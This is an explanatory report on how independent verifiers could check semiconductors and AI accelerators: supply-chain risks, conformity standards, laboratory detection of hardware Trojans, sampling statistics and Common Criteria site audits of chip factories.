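# Neutral third-party verifiers for semiconductor supply chains

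## What an independent chip verifier checks, and for whom

A neutral third-party verifier for semiconductors examines chips, or the factories that make them, and reports its findings to parties who distrust each other. It is independent of both the firm that makes a claim about a chip and the buyer or government that relies on the claim. A defence ministry might want a verifier to confirm that nobody has altered the processors in its equipment. An export control agency might want to know where a shipment of AI accelerators (chips built to train and run AI models) ended up. A government negotiating limits on computing power would want a count of the accelerators its rivals have made. As of December 2026, no body does all of this for rival governments, though companies, laboratories and national agencies each do some of it.

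### How a chip is made

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), a paper on hidden circuit changes, notes that most firms that design advanced chips no longer own a factory that can make them. They send their designs to a foundry, a chip factory (or "fab") that works for outside customers. SEMI (2026), a chip industry trade association, summarised a conference talk in which Daniel O'Loughlin of the chip designer Qualcomm listed the organisations that may be involved with a single chip. They include design teams in several countries, mask shops, foundries, packaging firms and distributors, and no company sees the whole path.

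In the first stage, design, engineers describe what the chip must do, and software turns the description into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, a set of drawings for the chip's layers. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, so an attacker could alter a licensed block, a design file or the software itself. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls the build of a design tool could tamper with the chip at logic synthesis, at placement and routing, or at the final signoff checks. *Left of Fab* (2024) raises a more speculative case, in which someone corrupts the tests that engineers use to validate the design. Tampering this early makes later inspection harder, because the finished chip will match its flawed design. Designs can also be stolen, and O'Loughlin's list of causes includes insiders who misuse design files, insecure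 transfers and weak controls on subcontractors.

A mask shop then converts the layout into photomasks, the patterned plates that a fab uses to print each layer on silicon. Anyone who alters the layout file on its way to the mask shop, or tampers with a mask, changes every chip the fab prints from it.

The fab builds the chip by repeating a cycle of photolithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. During this process, a rogue engineer or a compromised foundry could insert or replace logic cells. Engineers call such a hidden, deliberate change a hardware Trojan, and ordinary testing can miss it. The fab could also make more chips than were ordered. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) lists the fab as the potential adversary for overproduction, cloning and counterfeiting.

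Next, a packaging and test company (OSAT) cuts the wafer into dies, packages them and tests the packaged chips. The test results determine how many chips can be sold, but Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* that later processing of the data can change whether a device counts as good. That leaves room for miscounting. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, if 75 percent of the dies work but the records show 70 percent, 3,000 good chips are missing from the records.

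Distributors, board makers and repair shops handle the chip after that. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) identifies programming, repair and refurbishment as the stages where firmware (the software built into a device) is most likely to be altered, because a legitimate reprogramming job can hide the change. Shipping papers can name a false buyer, and counterfeiters can copy a chip's identification number.

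The industry's proposed remedy is a digital chain of custody. As Semiconductor Engineering describes it, the fab, the packaging company and the board factory would each issue a signed certificate that refers back to the one before. This protects well against outsiders but less well against the signers, because each firm certifies its own work. A dishonest packaging company can sign a false yield figure with a valid key. The chain is also far from complete. The industry has no commonly accepted method, packaging plants lag behind fabs in tracking parts, and Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, a maker of factory data software, put the price of one common design, a shared ledger, at $100,000 or more per factory.

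### Four claims instead of one "trusted chip"

Policymakers often combine all these worries in a call for "trusted chips". In *Trusted Chips*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Andreas Schumacher objects to the phrase and identifies five goals behind it: control of critical technologies, enforcement of export controls, protection of sensitive data against compromised chips, less reliance on suppliers that do not operate on market terms, and a commercially viable industry. These goals conflict. Security features cost money, and the processors and memories that could run them make up only 20 to 30 percent of the semiconductor market. Power chips and sensors lack the computing capacity.

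The goals also require different degrees of certainty. Schumacher suggests that a trade measure might count as a success at 80 percent, an export control agency might be satisfied with 95 percent compliance, and a defence buyer could demand more than either. A buyer who fears sabotage cares about the chips coming in, while an export control agency cares about those going out. Schumacher advises agreeing on specific objectives and refining the tools that governments already have.

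That is a strong argument against a single certification of trust, but a much weaker one against verifiers if each checks a precisely stated claim. Four claims cover most of what buyers and governments ask.

The first check is whether a chip's performance exceeds what its maker claims. This matters most to governments that restrict exports of chips above some level of computing power. A laboratory can measure performance on a finished chip without seeing the design, and a United States rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 accelerator relies on such tests.

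Integrity is harder to check. The verifier must establish that the chip matches its design and contains nothing else, which requires the layout or a known-good chip for comparison. Methods range from imaging every chip without damaging it to taking apart a small random sample. A good result on the sample applies to the rest of the shipment only if all the chips came from the same production run.

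Examining a single chip cannot establish how many chips the fab made or where they went. In the past, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one or more employees would watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. That was expensive and open to abuse, and it does not scale easily to millions of chips. Questions also remain after delivery. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguishes where a chip is from who uses it and for what purpose, and each needs its own check.

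The last claim is site security, meaning that the factory protects its customers' designs and its stock. Auditors check this on the premises, and certification schemes for chip sites already exist. A site certificate covers the plant, so it does not certify any particular chip that leaves it.

### Makers, buyers and third parties

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for this kind of work, classifies checks by the interest of whoever performs them. The Slovenian standards institute has issued it as a national standard (SIST, 2020). A first-party check is done by the maker or a consultant it controls. A second-party check is done by someone with an interest in using the product, such as a purchaser, an outside auditor acting for the purchaser and under its control, or a regulator protecting consumers and the public. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user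 interest in the product. On this reading, even an honest inspector sent to a fab by a ministry is not a third party.

Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation are easy to confuse. Testing uses a set procedure to determine a characteristic, such as how fast a chip multiplies. Inspection means examining an item and deciding whether it meets requirements, sometimes on professional judgement alone. ISO (2026), the international standards organisation, includes quantity among the things an inspection can cover, so a count of wafers would qualify. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product or process has met its requirements. Accreditation is a higher body's finding that a tester, inspector or certifier is competent and impartial.

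The standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, for inspection bodies ISO/IEC 17020, and for bodies that certify products ISO/IEC 17065. DIN, the German standards institute, describes product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 as a third-party activity by definition. That standard is under revision, and DIN (2026) took comments on the final draft until 28 October. None of the three is specific to chips. For instance, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) mentions that the assessors who check the cybersecurity of American defence contractors must meet ISO/IEC 17020.

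ISO/IEC 17020 classifies inspection bodies by their independence. The 2012 edition had Types A, B and C, but the third edition, which ISO published in March 2026, has only Type A and "Type non-A". According to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide by Australia's accreditation body, NATA, a Type A body must be independent of the parties involved, which now expressly include purchasers and regulators. It may not design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, or similar competing items. It also may not belong to a company that does any of these things, or have links to one through shared owners, directors or contracts that could influence a result.

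The non-A grade is much looser. The organisation must separate inspection from its other work, and the same person may not both make and inspect an item unless the scheme explicitly allows it. A foundry's own inspection department could therefore qualify, so a buyer who reads "accredited inspection body" on a report should ask which type it is. *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, from the British accreditation service UKAS, gives existing bodies three years to move to the new edition, so the answer may be based on either edition for some time.

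### Independent of a company, neutral between states

These rules deal with commercial pressure, so a body can satisfy all of them and still be unacceptable to a foreign government. In 2014 European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, considered whether a state inspection body with the power to impose fines could have Type A status. It found no impediment, so long as the organisation and its staff were not involved in making, supplying or using what they inspected. That answer concerned the 2012 edition of the standard. The parties involved now include purchasers and regulators, so a state inspectorate may find it harder to qualify where its own government is also the buyer.

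An inspection body owes confidentiality to its client, the person or organisation that requested the inspection. If the law compels it to release the client's information, it must notify the client "unless prohibited by law", in the wording NATA reproduces. A laboratory could therefore give a foreign chip design to its own government without telling the designer and still comply with the standard, so an accreditation audit would not count this as a fault.

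Rival states already cooperate on accrediting laboratories. The signatories to the recognition arrangement of ILAC, the international body for laboratory accreditation, include accreditation bodies from the United States, China, Russia and Iran. China's joined the arrangement for testing in November 2000, on the same day as one of the American ones. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), which replaced ILAC and its sister organisation for certification on 1 January, keeps the system of peer evaluation, in which accreditation bodies assess one another. A future verifier could build on this system. But the signatories accept only that a laboratory in a rival state is competent and commercially impartial, which does not reassure a ministry that fears sabotage by that state.

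### One order, four countries

Suppose a ministry in country A buys accelerators from a designer in country B. A foundry in country C fabricates them, and a company in country D packages them.

Performance is the easiest claim to check. Once the chips arrive, the ministry can measure them in its own laboratory with little need for permission. If the government of B limits exports by computing power, it will want the chips measured before they leave, and it can make the test a condition of the licence. Neither government has to trust the other's figure, because both can repeat the test on chips of the same model.

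The ministry owns the chips but not the design, so an integrity check requires the designer in B to release a reference. The foundry in C may also have to agree if the layout contains its own cells, and B's government may have a say because export controls can cover chip technology as well as chips. A laboratory in B would get the files more easily, but it works under B's law, and a buyer worried about hidden changes would suspect B first. A laboratory in A would ease the buyer's worry but leave the designer fearing for its secrets. Integrity is the claim for which a neutral body would be most useful, but checking it would also require that body to hold the most valuable secrets.

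Counting the chips requires seeing the foundry's wafer records in C and the yield and scrap records in D. The ministry probably has no contract with either firm, since it buys from the designer. Access would depend on the two companies, their governments, and other customers whose orders appear in the same records.

Where the chips end up is primarily a concern for B's government, which may continue to claim control over them long after the sale. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that a United States rule of November 2026 requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for American licences to obtain advanced chips, because Washington sees a higher risk of diversion to China. The same article refers to earlier reporting that the Commerce Department had turned a blind eye to smuggled Nvidia chips. A state can have reasons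 not to check where chips go, which is an argument for an outside verifier even when nobody disputes the state's authority.

Site security depends on C and D. The foundry can admit an evaluation laboratory that its customers accept, and one report can then serve many buyers. Admitting inspectors from A's government is harder, because the foundry also holds the designs of other customers, who never agreed to the visit.

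Allies can simplify some of this verification among themselves. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a November declaration in which the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and six other countries agreed to cooperate against theft and smuggling of AI technology. Asked about it, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. If A, B, C and D all belong to such a group, a laboratory in any of them might satisfy the rest. If A is outside the group, the group's inspectors represent the other side.

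The closest thing to a third-party verifier of where chips end up exists only as a proposal. Avellar writes that exported chips could be checked by the American export control agency, the exporter, or an independent auditor accredited by the agency, but that no accreditation system exists yet. Such auditors would also depend on a single government for their standing. Between the United States and China, verification is still at the research stage. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper of 24 November on checking AI safety commitments, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research, testing and talks with the authorities.

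## What laboratory tests can find in a finished chip

A laboratory can check only two of the four claims, performance and integrity, on a finished chip without visiting a factory. Measuring performance takes little more than a circuit board and a program, but the most thorough search for a hardware Trojan takes days of microscope work and destroys the chip.

### Running the chip

To measure performance, a technician mounts the chip on a board with power and cooling, loads software that repeats a known calculation, and times it. The test requires a working chip and the maker's driver software, and it does not damage the chip. The result is only a minimum, because firmware can hold a chip below its full speed and a later update could remove the limit. A verifier who certifies that a chip stays under the performance ceiling for export needs to know whether the maker permanently disabled part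 of the circuit or only limited the chip's speed in software.

A laboratory can test a chip much as factories check for manufacturing defects, by feeding it chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. This can expose a Trojan that constantly corrupts results, but it will almost certainly miss one that activates only on a rare input. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip verification from the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, gives the example of a Trojan that activates only on one particular 64-bit value. There are about 18 billion billion such values, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

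A laboratory can also measure the current that a chip draws, or the time that each operation takes, and compare the results with those from a chip it already trusts. Added circuitry that is always switched on draws power, so it may show up even when every output is correct. The equipment is cheap by the standards of chip inspection, and the test does not damage the chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Kolja Dorschel and colleagues recommend that laboratories do this routinely, but only as a complement to physical inspection, since a Trojan with a rare enough trigger stays inactive during the test.

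### Taking the chip apart

The transistors sit at the bottom of a chip, on the silicon, with layers of wiring stacked above them. Designers build most logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one operation, and put filler cells in the gaps. An inspector can strip the wiring from the top, one layer at a time, and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, or remove the silicon from the back and photograph only the cells. The second method takes fewer steps but doesn't show the upper wiring, and both methods destroy the chip.

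In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues took the second route in a controlled test on four chips. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing technology: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Thorben Moos had designed them during his doctorate, so the team had the layouts. Nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos changed the layout files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. For each chip, four changes made it look as if the factory had put a logic cell in place of filler, and six made it look as if the factory had swapped one logic cell for another. In total, there were 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The colleagues who searched for them did not know what to look for or where.

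The researchers milled the chips from the back, etched away the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, and stitched together several thousand microscope images. Software then aligned the images with the layout, corrected a slight distortion from the stitching, and cut out every cell. It flagged any filler position that contained vias, the metal contacts that show up as bright dots, and compared each logic cell with a sample cell of the same type.

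The search found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. Dorschel's team, which included Moos, later compared only the positions of the vias in the same images and found every swapped cell.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
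| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for swapped cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Swapped cells found, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for swapped cells | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

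At 65 nm, the newer method raised more than 5,000 false alarms because bright blemishes in the images looked like vias, and a person would have to check each alarm. Dorschel and colleagues suggest running both methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

The test conditions favoured the inspectors. They had the exact layout of a chip that a member of their own team had designed, and the changes were at random positions, whereas a real attacker would pick the swaps that are hardest to see. Even so, a single speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

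Die size is the larger difficulty for a verifier of AI chips. The microscope needed 36 hours to cover less than one square millimetre at 28 nm. At that speed, a large accelerator die of 800 square millimetres would occupy one microscope for more than three years. Microscopes built for chip inspection would be faster, and a laboratory could run several at once, but an advanced one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Flashbots.

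### Changes that microscope images miss

Even with better images, this kind of inspection would probably miss an attacker's swap of two cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared the cell types in all four manufacturing libraries and found that each contained pairs that perform different functions but look the same or almost the same from the back. The 28 nm library had five pairs with identical via patterns. The team expects the problem to be worse in newer generations, though it had only one library from each generation.

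Designers can prevent this problem by excluding lookalike cells from the start. When the team barred the nine cell types in those five pairs from a 28 nm processor design, the chip's area grew by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. A swap would then stand out, because no cell in the design would have a lookalike. A verifier cannot impose this on an existing chip, but it could ask whether the designer took the precaution.

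Other alterations leave the cells' layout as drawn. Chipmakers dope silicon with small amounts of other elements to control how each region conducts, and the choice of dopant determines how a transistor behaves. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) presents Trojans that change only the doping. The metal, the transistor gates and the outlines of the active regions stay the same, so comparing ordinary images of the chip with the layout does not reveal the Trojans.

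They worked out two cases. The first was a random number generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces secret keys. The altered version drew on only 32 random bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. It still passed the chip's built-in self-test, and its output passed the standard randomness tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The second was an encryption circuit in which they changed two gates. The circuit still calculated correctly, so it would pass any functional test, but its power consumption now revealed the secret key to anyone who knew how to read it. It also resisted many of the common power-analysis attacks, so a laboratory that tried only those would have passed it.

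A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an inspector can see such changes after all. They stripped a purpose-built chip down to its contact layer, where areas with different doping appear lighter or darker under an electron microscope. They could tell all four possible doping combinations apart, but the method needs up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer requires. Inspectors can therefore detect dopant changes on a small chip or in a suspicious region, but Dorschel and colleagues expect good dopant-sensitive images of a whole die to be costly and difficult to get.

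Researchers made all these Trojans, so the detection rates above measure performance against academic imitations. Becker and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had yet found a real one.

### X-rays and infrared light

X-rays penetrate a chip, so in principle an inspector could examine every chip and still deliver it. The sharpest technique, ptychography, uses a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. The sample moves through the beam in tiny overlapping steps, a detector records the scattered X-rays at each step, and software reconstructs an image from the overlaps. Repeating this at many angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

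Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that researchers at the Swiss institute imaged a chip at a resolution of 15 nm in 2017 and have since reached 4 nm on a commercial chip, which is sharp enough to show individual transistors. But they first had to cut a piece less than five thousandths of a millimetre wide out of the chip with an ion beam. This preparation destroyed the chip, although the X-rays themselves did negligible harm. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data for that piece took 40 hours.

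A variant called laminography tilts a flat sample in the beam, so nobody has to cut out a piece. In the first demonstration, the institute imaged a region about 0.05 millimetres on a side in a 16 nm chip, at 18.9 nm resolution. The instrument in *LamNI* can cover 12 by 12 millimetres by joining scans. Some preparation is still common. For *BeST* (2026), researchers at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg exposed the die of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller and thinned it from the back before scanning it.

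Speed is the main obstacle to X-ray scanning. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) reports a 12.5-hour scan of a 16 nm chip, covering an area of 25 by 93 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). At that rate, one square millimetre would take over seven months, compared with a day or two for the electron microscope, although the X-ray scan also captures the wiring. Finer detail takes much longer, because the number of X-ray photons needed for a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, according to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*. Seeing features half as large therefore takes 16 times as many photons.

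The machines are improving quickly. *New X-Ray Microscope Cuts 3D Imaging Time from a Day to an Hour*, from ASNT, a professional society for non-destructive testing, reports that an instrument at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York resolved a microelectronics sample to better than 20 nm in three dimensions. After its upgrade, the Swiss synchrotron could in theory collect the 4 nm data in about one hour instead of 40. Even so, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who include the scientists behind the record, write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

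Few verifiers will have a synchrotron, but Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray*, built a laboratory instrument at NIST from a modified electron microscope. On a 130 nm chip, it reached a resolution of 75 to 80 nm and imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres in ten hours, though they estimate that two hours would have been enough. At the ten-hour rate, imaging a square millimetre of the same six circuit layers would take about three years. They had also thinned the chip to those layers and a little silicon. They say the industry has no great option for fast, nondestructive in-house imaging below 500 nm.

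Coarser X-ray inspection of whole parts is already a commercial service. Mynavi News' *JFEテクノリサーチ、空間分解能0.40μmの3次元X線顕微鏡による非破壊解析サービスを開始* (2026) describes one offered by JFE Techno-Research, a Japanese laboratory. Its machine accepts samples up to 300 millimetres across and has a best resolution of 0.40 micrometres. The laboratory imaged a commercial processor about 40 millimetres square without cutting it and could see the joints between stacked dies, including wiring less than 2 micrometres wide. A verifier could use this to spot an extra or replaced die in a package, but a swapped cell would be far too small to see.

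Infrared imaging can also inspect a chip without destroying it, because infrared light passes through silicon and stops at metal. Flashbots describes a technique that shows which parts of a chip have no transistors, so a large amount of added circuitry would be visible in areas that should be empty. The trigger activated by a 64-bit value needs more than 100 logic gates, which may be enough to be visible. The technique misses small changes and changes to doping. It also requires exposing the back of the chip, which rules out some coatings that protect against tampering.

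### The newest chips

The controlled detection tests stop at 28 nm, several generations behind current AI chips. On the newest chips, the area to inspect is a bigger problem than resolution. Features are larger than the generation names suggest. At 2 nm, according to Flashbots, transistor gates repeat about every 45 nm and the finest metal lines about every 20 nm, which electron microscopes can easily resolve. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* reports images of prototypes of the newest transistor type, detailed enough to measure the roughness of a channel 5 nm thick. That work is meant for engineers improving a manufacturing process, whereas an inspector who wants to rule out a Trojan has to cover more than 100 million transistors in every square millimetre.

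*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest using 7 nm chip layouts that had not been manufactured. Four teams with 23 designers in total tried to harden their layouts, and three experts then tried to insert Trojans. Even the best-defended layouts still had openings for Trojans. The contest did not test whether an inspector could find the Trojans in finished chips, but it suggests that careful design will not remove the need for inspection.

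### Why the inspector needs a reference design

An inspector can judge images of a chip only by comparing them with a reference design. The best reference is the final layout file, which the designer and the foundry each have.

Neither is usually free to hand over the layout, because it contains the foundry's standard cells. The foundry supplies these under confidentiality agreements because they reveal how its process works. According to Flashbots, these agreements extend to the layout, so a designer cannot publish it even when the rest of the chip is its own work. Many chips also contain blocks licensed from other firms, such as memory controllers, and those firms would have to agree to the layout's release too.

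If they refuse, the inspector can compare the chips with one another and look for odd ones out. This works if someone replaced a few chips in transit, but not if someone changed the photomasks, because every chip will then contain the same Trojan. A single chip known to be good would serve as a reference, but Becker and colleagues, who list this option, leave open how to get one. The inspector could also reconstruct the circuit from images, but would then have to work out the purpose of millions of cells without knowing what the designer wanted.

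Some checks may need only part of the design. The software in Puschner's test needed a list of the cells with their names and positions, and it took its sample cells from the images. The team published its images with reduced, anonymised layouts. A maker could give a verifier a similar file without releasing the full design. The verifier could then search for added and swapped cells but could not check the wiring.

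The Flashbots essay also describes a committee that would see the full layout and certify one set of images as correct. Other laboratories could then compare chips with those images without seeing the layout. One honest member would be enough to stop a false certificate. However, the foundry would choose the members, and a foundry that guards its layouts may object to the images too. Chips built entirely on published processes avoid the problem, but the most advanced published process that Flashbots lists is 130 nm, and the same chip can cost 20 times as much to make at 130 nm as at 28 nm.

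Comparing a chip with a reference cannot reveal tampering at the design stage, because the chip will match the reference. To find such tampering, an inspector has to examine the design itself, which requires access to even more of the maker's secrets, as British reviewers of Huawei's source code found.

### How many chips to test

Destructive inspection can cover only some of the chips in a shipment, so the verifier has to decide how many to take. Suppose a share *p* of the chips carries an alteration and the test always finds it. A randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a probability *c* of catching at least one altered chip, the verifier needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no larger than 1 − *c*, which gives

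n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

To be 95 percent confident of including at least one altered chip, the verifier must test 299 chips if 1 percent are altered and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. The number needed is roughly three divided by the fraction altered. If each chip took as long as the 28 nm chip in Puschner's test, 299 chips would take one microscope more than 14 months.

The formula assumes a very large shipment. In a small one, each chip tested noticeably reduces the number left, so the verifier can test slightly fewer. If 10 chips in a shipment of 10,000 carry the alteration, the verifier must test about 2,600 instead of 2,995, which still destroys about a quarter of the shipment. If an attacker altered just one chip, for instance because it was going to a particular ministry, the verifier would have to destroy 9,500 of the 10,000 to be 95 percent sure of finding it.

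Detection is much easier if the attacker changed the masks, because every chip made from them is altered and a thorough inspection of one is enough. Sampling therefore works much better against a compromised foundry than against a few chips substituted later.

If a test catches an altered chip only half the time, the verifier has to test about twice as many chips, 598 instead of 299 in the 1 percent case. This holds only if the misses are random, as when dust covers the altered cell. If the attacker swapped a cell for one that looks identical in the images, the test will miss the Trojan on every chip, however many the verifier examines.

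The 95 percent figure means that if at least 1 percent of the chips were altered, a sample of 299 would have revealed this 95 times out of 100. It is not the probability that the shipment is clean, and the test cannot reliably rule out alterations in fewer than 1 percent of the chips.

### From the sample to the shipment

The buyer receives chips that the laboratory did not take apart. A clean result applies to them only if the verifier drew the tested sample at random from the same production run and nobody swapped any chips afterwards.

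If the maker chooses the samples, or knows in advance which serial numbers the verifier will ask for, it can ensure that only good chips are tested, and the sampling arithmetic is then invalid. A sound procedure would draw the serial numbers only after the shipment is complete and sealed, by a method that neither side controls. The same concern applies to the United States rule on exports of Nvidia's H200, which also allows sampling.

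The chain of custody must stay unbroken from when the sample is drawn until the buyer opens the crate. If a distributor or repair shop can open the seals along the way, the chips that arrive may not be the ones covered by the verifier's report. Flashbots also proposes assigning chips to buyers at random, so that an attacker cannot direct an altered chip at one customer. This would help against a single altered chip, which sampling cannot catch, but it requires buyers to order interchangeable parts through a common pool, which a defence ministry may not accept.

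Destructive tests also make disputes hard to settle. The laboratory can show its microscope images, but they do not prove which chip they came from, and the chip has been destroyed. A dishonest verifier could frame a manufacturer with images of another part, or skip the work and report a pass. For non-destructive tests, Flashbots suggests sending some approved chips to a second verifier and slipping in chips that should fail. After a destructive test, a second laboratory can only test other chips from the same sealed lot. If those are clean, either the first laboratory was wrong or the alteration was rare, and the second test cannot show which.

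## Independent audits of chip factories under Common Criteria

The records that link a tested chip to the rest of its production run are inside the factory. Outside auditors already visit chip factories, including some owned by TSMC, Samsung and a Chinese foundry. They check how well each site protects security chips, the kind used in bank cards and passports. They work under Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating IT security.

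Under Common Criteria, the maker of a product writes a security target, a document that lists the threats the product should withstand and its protections against them. An evaluation laboratory checks the product against that document. A certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Evaluation depth ranges from evaluation assurance level 1 (EAL1) to EAL7. From EAL3 upwards, the evaluator must also examine security at the sites where the maker designs and manufactures the product, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), a rulebook from the security agencies of six European countries.

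A foundry that makes security chips for ten customers could face ten audits of the same building. Site certification allows a single audit of the factory, separate from any particular chip, and the customers reuse the result in their own product evaluations.

### From application to certificate

ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, describes its site certification procedure in detail in *Certification critères communs de la sécurité offerte par les sites* (2025). The procedure begins with an application by a sponsor, usually the company that runs the site. The sponsor chooses the laboratory, and both sign the application. ANSSI can reject it if the security objectives look inadequate. Otherwise, the agency appoints a certifier from its own staff to follow the case.

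The application includes a site security target, which the fab writes about itself. *Site Security Target of Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited* (Fei, 2025) is a 52-page public example written by an employee in the Chinese foundry's customer quality department. It lists the buildings the audit covers and the assets the fab has to protect there: customers' layout files, test data, masks, wafers and scrap. It then lists the threats to these assets and the fab's measures against them.

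The laboratory reviews documentation before it visits the fab. ANSSI's *Visite de l'environnement de développement* (2025) allows the visit only when the visit's results are the one thing still missing for a pass. The fab fills in its part of a checklist, and the laboratory draws up a programme for the visit. The evaluation's steering committee must approve the programme at least a month ahead, so the fab knows about the audit in advance.

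On site, the evaluators interview staff, review records and ask for demonstrations of how the work is done. They must keep to matters that concern Common Criteria. The agency's certifier may attend, but only as an observer, and must attend if the laboratory is seeking its first licence.

Evaluators can record a remark, when something meets the criteria but could be better, or a non-conformity, when it does not meet them. A remark does not prevent a pass. To clear a non-conformity, the fab proposes a correction and the laboratory decides what proof it wants, such as a new procedure, a log, an invoice or a second visit. If the fab cannot fix a weakness that affects only confidentiality, the laboratory may still close the non-conformity, provided that later product evaluations give no credit for the secrecy of the design and so, in effect, assume that an attacker already has it. The procedure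 makes no such exception for a weakness that would let someone alter a product.

The laboratory sends its report to the agency and the sponsor at the same time. If the verdict is fail, the agency asks the laboratory to work with the sponsor until the verdict can be pass, though the sponsor may give up at any point. After a pass, the certifier reviews the report and may demand further documents or repeated work before the agency's director general signs the certificate.

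ANSSI also lets the sponsor keep both the certificate and the report confidential, so the public record contains only passes, and outsiders cannot work out how many fabs failed or withdrew. A buyer who wants to check an unpublished certificate has to email the sponsor and copy in the agency, which confirms or corrects the reply. The agency can withdraw certificates, and it can re-examine one if it later suspects that the fab supplied false information.

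### What the auditors look for

The Joint Interpretation Library wrote the Minimum Site Security Requirements with input from smart-card vendors, laboratories and the agencies. The requirements cover areas such as staff, buildings, networks and incident handling, and for each control they give an objective and the measures that normally achieve it. A site may replace or omit a measure if it can justify the change, so much depends on the laboratory's judgement. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security management, is neither necessary nor enough to pass.

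Fei describes the security measures at the Hua Hong site, a working fab. Two or three levels of access control separate the street from the sensitive rooms. Where there are only two, entry requires a PIN or fingerprint as well as a badge. An alarm must go off early enough for guards to respond before an intruder reaches anything sensitive. A firewall separates the site from the internet, and the production network is separate from the office network. Staff who handle sensitive items undergo criminal background checks and sign a confidentiality clause. To make bribery harder, either an automated system or two employees must confirm each handover.

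The fab protects scrap as carefully as good chips, because a thief can study a defective chip to learn how the design works. It keeps scrap in a secure store and destroys it under supervision, or returns it to the customer. It ships finished wafers to an address the customer supplied over a secure channel, and staff can change that address only through a controlled process.

The most important measure for a future verifier is "zero balance", as the site security target calls it. The fab tracks every sensitive product device by device, including defective ones, and compares what came in with what went out, so a missing chip should show up as a gap in the records.

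### One report, many products

After the visit, the laboratory writes a Site Technical Audit Report. *Star Methodology* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes the report's purpose as letting other laboratories and certification bodies reuse the findings for similar products, including those of other companies. In France, before the findings can be reused, the laboratory evaluating the product must make sure that the maker still follows the audited procedures and that its premises and systems are at least equivalent to those the auditors saw.

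Visit results are normally usable for one year, but ANSSI extends this to two and a half years if the laboratory has applied the Minimum Site Security Requirements. Certificates from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) run on a similar cycle. The one in BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2024) ran from March 2024 to May 2026, and its successor, in BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2026), is valid until 2 June 2028. For most of the time between audits, a buyer relies on the fab's own monitoring.

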